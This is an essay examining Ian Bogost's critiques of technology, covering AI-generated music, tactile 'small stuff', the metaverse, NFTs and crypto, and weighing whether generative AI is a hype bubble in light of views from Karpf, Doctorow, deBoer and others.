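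The Velvet Sundown is a small indication of how AI makes online life worse. Musicians who make background music themselves have to write, play and record it, and few bands could release two albums in a month with another nearly ready. Someone with a music generator can keep producing tracks, and each one competes with human-made music for a place on a playlist. Briefly's summary adds that much art is repetitive and widely available online, which makes it vulnerable to generative AI. This supports Bogost's case, because art was already repetitive and AI made it possible to copy a style at almost no cost.

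One band can't show how much human music AI has displaced, but the Velvet Sundown does show how streaming and AI can both play a part. Streaming can explain why so many people were willing to play the band, and AI explains why there could soon be thousands like it.

### The Small Stuff

Streaming is one case of a broader loss that Bogost describes in his book *The Small Stuff*. He calls the loss dematerialization, meaning that software and automation have gradually removed physical contact with ordinary things from daily life. People lose gratification, the small and immediate pleasure of touching, hearing or smelling something.

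The book grew out of an Atlantic essay about how electric cars would end the manual transmission. According to Design Better, he considered the essay a throwaway until the strong response convinced him that readers were mourning the feeling of dropping a gear into place. His other examples are even smaller, such as the click of an elevator button or the ridges on a coffee cup. On the podcast, he described running his hands over his walnut desk, which has no benefit for him beyond the smooth feel.

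Bogost distinguishes gratification, which comes through the senses, from happiness. He thinks people have learned to look for contentment in wealth, relationships and accomplishments, and to regard the senses as a distraction. Gratification also differs from "friction", a fashionable word for the difficulty that technology removes and that some critics want back. Bogost doesn't want life to be harder. When the writer Oliver Burkeman told him that it was difficult to get into the right frame of mind for sensory experience, Bogost was taken aback, because he thinks people can feel things with their fingertips whatever their frame of mind.

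*Finding happiness in simple tactile pleasures*, a 2026 Spectator review by a critic who admits to looking down on self-help books, calls Bogost's *The Small Stuff* "fundamentally right" about how to live. The book's advice is easier to accept than some of the history behind it. Bogost's examples of dematerialization include QR-code menus, digital tickets and self-checkout, but shoppers at a self-checkout handle every item, which a cashier used to do. The drivers who wrote in about their gearshifts were the ones who missed them, so we can't learn from their letters how everyone else felt about driving an automatic.

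Bogost connects AI to what he calls the efficiency loop, the habit of valuing outcomes and speed over the experience of doing things. Fetty reports that in Bogost's July talk at a science symposium, he said people were already stuck in the loop and now had "efficiency machines" to keep them there. He told the audience that if they used AI to turn out papers as fast as possible, they would be as guilty as the students they accused of cheating.

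Bogost has seen this in his own course on programming the Atari 2600, a 1970s game console with 128 bytes of working memory. A couple of years ago he could warn students that AI was useless for the work. By April 2026 it could more or less do it, and some students handed in code unlike anything he had shown them. They admitted using AI and said they had a million other things to do. Bogost agrees that this is cheating, but he blames the pressure of lives spent chasing one accomplishment after another without knowing why. He thinks students use AI to relieve that pressure. It also lets them skip the part of the course he values, because they can produce working code without understanding the machine.

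### Could AI get people off their screens?

Bogost's hopeful example is fixing a leak in his lawn irrigation system. In spring 2026 he photographed the faulty part, asked an AI how to mend it, then went outside and mended it. He told the podcast he was beginning to see evidence of AI "pushing people back into the world", though he wasn't sure it did this for anyone but him.

Bogost asked himself why he couldn't have just used YouTube or Reddit. He would have had to sit through ads on YouTube and then find the right part of the right video, or read through an eight-year-old argument on Reddit. Either would have kept him at a screen, whereas the AI told him what to do about the object in front of him. He said the AI isn't always right, but it was this time, and he ended up working on a part of his home that he had never really touched.

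He connects this to "performance before competence", an idea from research on learning. People sometimes learn best by attempting the whole of a difficult task before they have mastered the basics, as they do in a new job. AI makes such attempts easier. It has no body, so it can describe an irrigation valve but can't feel one, and the person still has to do the physical part. The Atari assignment is different because AI could do all of it and leave the student with nothing to handle.

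In TIME that August, Bogost contrasted this possibility with the usual practice of designing technology to capture attention. His pleasure at avoiding a wait is surprising, because two years earlier he had missed the slow web, where waiting made people click deliberately. The two positions are compatible if what matters is what people do next, since a faster web page leads them to another page but a faster repair manual can get them back to the garden. But someone who saves 20 minutes on YouTube may spend them on TikTok instead of going outside.

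The hope is harder to reconcile with his distrust of technology companies. In 2021 he described Google and Facebook as data companies that collect what people reveal when they search and click, and use it to sell advertising. A photograph of a broken valve, with questions about the house, is the kind of data such a company would want. In his metaverse essay, he warned that the industry wanted a share of the hours people spend buying cars and growing herbs. Bogost doesn't make the connection, but a chatbot that guides every household repair would give its maker a share of those hours without requiring a headset.

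He has been gentler with AI companies than with social media companies on other matters too. On the podcast he stood by his earlier statement that he was glad AI had ingested his books. He argued that a published work no longer belongs to its author and readers may do as they like with it, though he treated the taking of pirated copies as a slightly different topic. He returned to the show in July, and the summary of TWiT's *The 1AM Bus to Chinatown* (2026) lists the privacy risks of AI-powered apps among the subjects discussed.

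A tool can help its users even if its makers have selfish motives, as LinkedIn helped Bogost find work for his studio. But his account of social media's history describes useful services that got worse once investors demanded growth. In the April interview, he didn't say what would keep a chatbot from getting worse in the same way, for example by showing advertisements before the repair instructions and encouraging users to keep chatting afterward.

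## Did generative AI go the way of the metaverse and crypto?

Bogost doesn't say that generative AI will go the way of the metaverse and crypto, and in these essays and talks he never likens the AI boom to either. His 2022 attack on Web3 in The Atlantic, published nine months before ChatGPT came out, doesn't mention AI. A reader can draw the comparison from his essays, since he distrusts the sellers' motives in each. But some of his remarks on AI weigh against the comparison. He has written that AI images let people visualize any idea in a way they couldn't have imagined before, and in April 2024 he took his own boredom with AI as a sign that it was catching on. The earlier boom he has discussed in the same interview as AI is the dot-com boom, judging by the title of the New York Academy of Sciences podcast episode, *Ian Bogost on Being an Interdisciplinarian, Lessons from the Dot-Com Era*.

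Other writers do make the comparison. A commentary in The Japan Times (2023) called the metaverse, Web3 and AI "mirages" that had brought in billions of dollars. An essay in Literary Hub lists NFTs and the metaverse among the crazes its author remembers, and predicts that AI hype will soon join them. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* describes a camp of debunkers who regard AI as "the latest crypto-style hustle".

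Whether they are right depends on how many people used each technology without speculating on it, how much money that use earned, how much the product improved, and which promises its makers kept.

### The metaverse

In 2021 Zuckerberg said that within about five years people would come to see Facebook as a metaverse company. Those five years have passed, and Dave Karpf, in *Oh no how what will happen to my pretend-mansion now?*, calls the metaverse "dead-dead" and puts Meta's spending on it at more than $80 billion. According to Meta's annual report for 2024, Reality Labs, the division that makes the company's headsets, smart glasses and virtual worlds, had an operating loss of $17.7 billion, more than eight times its revenue of about $2.1 billion. Much of that revenue came from selling devices, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone would pay to spend time in a virtual world.

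The devices did get better, as Karpf had predicted in Wired in 2021. He wrote that the goggles of 2026 would be better and cheaper, but that he wasn't sure what people would use them for. He called the industry's mistake the "Field of Dreams Fallacy", the belief that if you build something, people will come. Virtual swordfights turned out to be tiring, and after a year of pandemic video calls he doubted anyone wanted meetings to take up more of their attention. The founder of Magic Leap, a headset maker, bet him (a steak dinner, as Karpf remembers it) that the metaverse would arrive within five years.

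In Karpf's account, the metaverse failed in a slightly different way than Bogost expected. Bogost doubted that a complete metaverse was technically feasible, and worried about what would happen if the public accepted virtual versions of ordinary things. Karpf writes that the technical problems were largely solved by 2021, and that the public tried the metaverse and dropped it.

Emilie Grybos's *Regressive Futuring* (2026) partly supports Bogost's suspicion that Facebook wanted to escape its critics. Grybos analyzed Zuckerberg's 77-minute presentation of the new name and the accompanying letter, and reads them as a defense against a backlash that had been building for years. She argues that Zuckerberg repackaged the industry's old promises as a new future and acknowledged criticism only selectively. Her close reading can show how he wanted the company to look, but not whether he also believed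 what he was saying.

### NFTs and tokenized assets

Bogost mentions in his 2022 essay that Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had sold his first tweet as an NFT for almost $3 million. In April 2022 the buyer offered it for resale at $48 million, and CoinDesk reported a top bid of $280 when the auction closed. In January 2024 Twitter, by then called X, dropped the NFT profile pictures that had prompted Bogost to write the essay.

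One tweet is an extreme case, but it fits Bogost's account of what NFT traders were buying. The record still pointed to the same tweet, but people no longer expected somebody else to pay more for it. A few artists earned a living from NFTs for a while, though their income depended on buyers caught up in the same boom.

NFTs largely burned out, as Bogost had said they might. He had thought a securities market for digital data was more likely, and tokenized assets seem at first to fulfill that forecast. A tokenized asset is an ordinary investment whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, launched a tokenized fund in March 2024. The fund holds cash, US Treasury bills and similar short-term investments, and investors hold their shares as blockchain tokens.

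But the BlackRock fund uses the blockchain to keep records for an interest-paying asset that investors already wanted. Bogost had predicted something close to the reverse, that data nobody had treated as an investment, such as doorbell rings and package scans, would become collateral. Around the time he wrote, a group of enthusiasts was already selling NFTs of references to individual Olive Garden restaurants, but no substantial market in doorbell rings has followed.

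His 2017 warning that blockchain could consolidate power has held up better. The world's biggest asset manager has adopted the technology, which is at least a step in the direction he described, although a long way from the authoritarianism in his title.

The boom in digital collectibles collapsed, but crypto as a whole did not come to nothing. Stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, are useful for payments because nobody expects their price to rise, and the United States passed a law to regulate them in July 2025.

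### Generative AI in 2026

ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*, and OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users by February 2026. People kept using chatbots after the novelty wore off, which was still uncertain in 2024, when Bogost was bored with them. Almost none of these users can be speculating, since a chatbot's answers have no resale market.

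Many of these people pay nothing, and the revenue from those who do has to cover enormous computing costs. Karpf puts finances first among generative AI's main problems. He thinks the companies are overspending so badly that the whole economy might suffer when their revenue doesn't cover their costs. Some of that revenue may also come from startups that depend on investors' money, and that part would shrink if the boom ended.

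There is less doubt that the software has improved. The Yale Review describes agents that can take a task, work on it with other AIs, draft code and fill in a calendar. Bogost saw this improvement in his Atari programming course, where AI went from useless to more or less able to do the work in a couple of years.

Several of Bogost's early judgments are now out of date. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* gives the subtitle of his December 2022 essay as "Treat it like a toy, not a tool". That advice was sensible for ChatGPT when he wrote it, but it is wrong for software that can do his own students' programming assignments. The same is true of his 2023 judgments that language models are instruments for playing, not for knowing, and that nobody really wants a machine that can make anything.

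He was not alone. According to a passage on the same Language Log page, language models are good at surrealist prose but may never reliably infer what a user wants. An agent has to do a fair amount of this inference to carry out a task on its own.

One of Bogost's early arguments still holds. In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy, he wrote that what counts as convincing prose depends on the context, and working code doesn't show that a chatbot can write a magazine essay worth reading.

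OpenAI has not yet achieved its stated aim of building a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, though it is much closer than it was in 2022. Predictions about whole professions have done worse. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outpace them, according to Prospect. Nine years later, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had also hired 55 percent more radiologists.

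### How much do past booms prove?

If the same industry promised a revolution in 2021 and another in 2022, and neither came, it is reasonable to discount its next promise, though how much to discount it is a separate question.

This example uses invented numbers. If four out of five heavily promoted technologies fail, the odds that a new one succeeds are 1 to 4. If nine in ten successes, but only one in 20 failures, still have hundreds of millions of regular users after three years, then finding that a technology has such an audience multiplies the odds by 18, to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82 percent. The history of hype matters most at the beginning, when there is little other evidence. It was a good reason for caution about ChatGPT in December 2022, but much better evidence was available by 2026.

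Past crazes are also a less reliable guide to generative AI's odds than they seem. A list that runs from NFTs to the metaverse contains only failures because people leave out successes such as the smartphone. Those failures also overlapped. Kate Wagner (2023), in *Lessons From the Catastrophic Failure of the Metaverse*, describes how Zaha Hadid Architects, the Bjarke Ingels Group and other famous firms pledged to build virtual cities and offices, which cryptocurrency would pay for and NFTs would decorate. Some of the same enthusiasm, and presumably some of the same money, went into both crypto and the metaverse, so they shouldn't count as two independent tests of the industry's judgment.

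Karpf had better evidence for his own forecast than a general suspicion of hype. Seven years of headsets had launched with confident predictions, and none was widely used outside gaming. In 2026, he objected when people on social media began saying that generative AI sounded just like the metaverse. He agreed that the metaverse's failure shows no technology is inevitable. But he thinks AI's problems come from people and companies relying on it too much. In his view, firms overspend on it and push it into medicine, law and therapy, where it does damage, and some heavy users lose skills or their grip on reality. A virtual world that nobody uses doesn't cause these problems. Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge takes a similar middle position, according to AI Directory's summary of her column. She argues that NFTs, the metaverse and parts of the AI boom were built more for investors than for customers,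 but that AI is more useful than the other two.

A more ambitious version of the argument is that all these booms have the same cause. In *AI Hype and the End of Innovation*, the essayist Freddie deBoer thinks that technology companies need a new story because their old products have stopped growing. A $250 phone now does most of what a $1,000 one does, so people keep their phones longer. He sees the push to sell virtual reality as an earlier response to the same anxiety, and AI as the current one.

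That may well explain why executives talk as they do, but it doesn't show that their claims about the product are false, because companies seeking growth have every reason to promote a good invention too. DeBoer also wrote about the product itself, saying that AI was automating trivial tasks that adults could already do and saving them a few minutes. That description is now out of date, because agents draft code and carry out whole tasks. Nobody can yet check his longer-range forecast that this kind of AI will change human life significantly less than the internet did.

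### The case for a bubble

A useful technology can still be a bad investment. Bogost's history of the web includes the standard example, the 1990s rush to sell things online, which produced Amazon and eBay but also Pets.com and the dot-com crash. Many people who correctly predicted then that online shopping had a future still lost their money.

In *AI doomerism is misplaced*, a June 2026 Salon interview, the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow argues that AI is heading for a crash of this kind. He traces bubbles to the pressure on companies to keep growing, rather than simply to greed. A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay much more for a company they expect to grow. Once a company has sold to nearly everyone it can reach, its growth slows and its share price may fall. Executives paid in shares then have a good reason to announce the next big thing.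 The company also benefits from a high share price, because it can buy other firms with shares instead of cash.

The effect can be large. A textbook formula values a company at next year's payout to shareholders, divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which payouts grow. If investors require 8 percent and payouts grow by 5 percent a year, the company is worth about 33 times next year's payout. If growth falls to 2 percent, it is worth about 17 times that payout, so the company loses half its value even though next year's payout is the same.

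Doctorow adds that investors only need to believe that a salesman can persuade employers that AI can replace workers, whether or not they believe it themselves. They then need to sell their shares before disappointed customers want refunds. He says the bubble grew from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion in the year after he wrote his latest book, and that it will do more harm the longer it lasts. He isn't against the technology, and hopes people can salvage what is useful after the crash.

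Doctorow's $1.4 trillion, though, is the amount put into AI, and that spending is a bubble only to the extent that it won't earn a return. To earn 8 percent a year on it, the industry would need $112 billion in annual profit, after paying to replace computers as they wear out. That is about $124 for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, although businesses and other companies' customers would pay part of it. DeBoer asks the harder questions of who will pay when so much of AI is free and whether any company can survive the fight for market share. Doctorow's total doesn't settle either question, so it is compatible with both a crash and companies eventually earning enough to justify their spending.

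Much depends on how quickly customers change the way they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect this to take decades, because people and organizations adapt slowly however fast the software improves. Unusual situations are one obstacle. Self-driving cars, for example, took far longer than expected because they have to cope with things like snow and boxes falling off lorries. Prospect, using the Mayo Clinic as its example, finds that medicine fits this forecast well, since a hospital can adopt hundreds of models and still need doctors for the rest of the job.

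If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, investors have more reason to worry than users. A hospital can take 15 years to reorganize around a new tool and still benefit, but a company that has borrowed heavily to pay for its computers can't wait that long for the hospital's money. Slow adoption could therefore bankrupt some AI companies even if all their claims about the technology turn out to be true.

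### What better software can't refute

Bogost's claims about what AI could do were the easiest to test, and several have failed. The rest of his critique doesn't depend on them. His argument that technology companies present a search for wealth as a gift to culture is about motives, which benchmark scores can neither confirm nor refute. Evidence could come from internal documents, or from a pattern of decisions in cases where doing what was good for users would cost the company money.

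His claims about the quality of life are even further from what benchmarks measure. Benchmarks measure only outcomes, and his complaint about the efficiency loop is that people already care too much about outcomes. Better software lets people skip doing things themselves in many more cases, which for Bogost makes the problem more pressing.

According to Fetty, Bogost also argued in his July 2026 talk that people misread Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. He thinks the question should be whether a machine can be interesting, compelling, persuasive and suited to the setting where someone uses it. A client who accepts an AI-made logo has answered part of that question, but perhaps not whether the machine can be interesting.

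Popularity doesn't settle the matter either. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, but billions used social media, which Bogost compares to cigarettes. Salon cites a Pew survey in which only 16 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40 percent expected it to be bad, but such predictions are a poor guide to how people's own days have changed. To test Bogost's claim, researchers would have to follow people as they hand tasks to AI, and find out what they do with the time and whether they miss the work.
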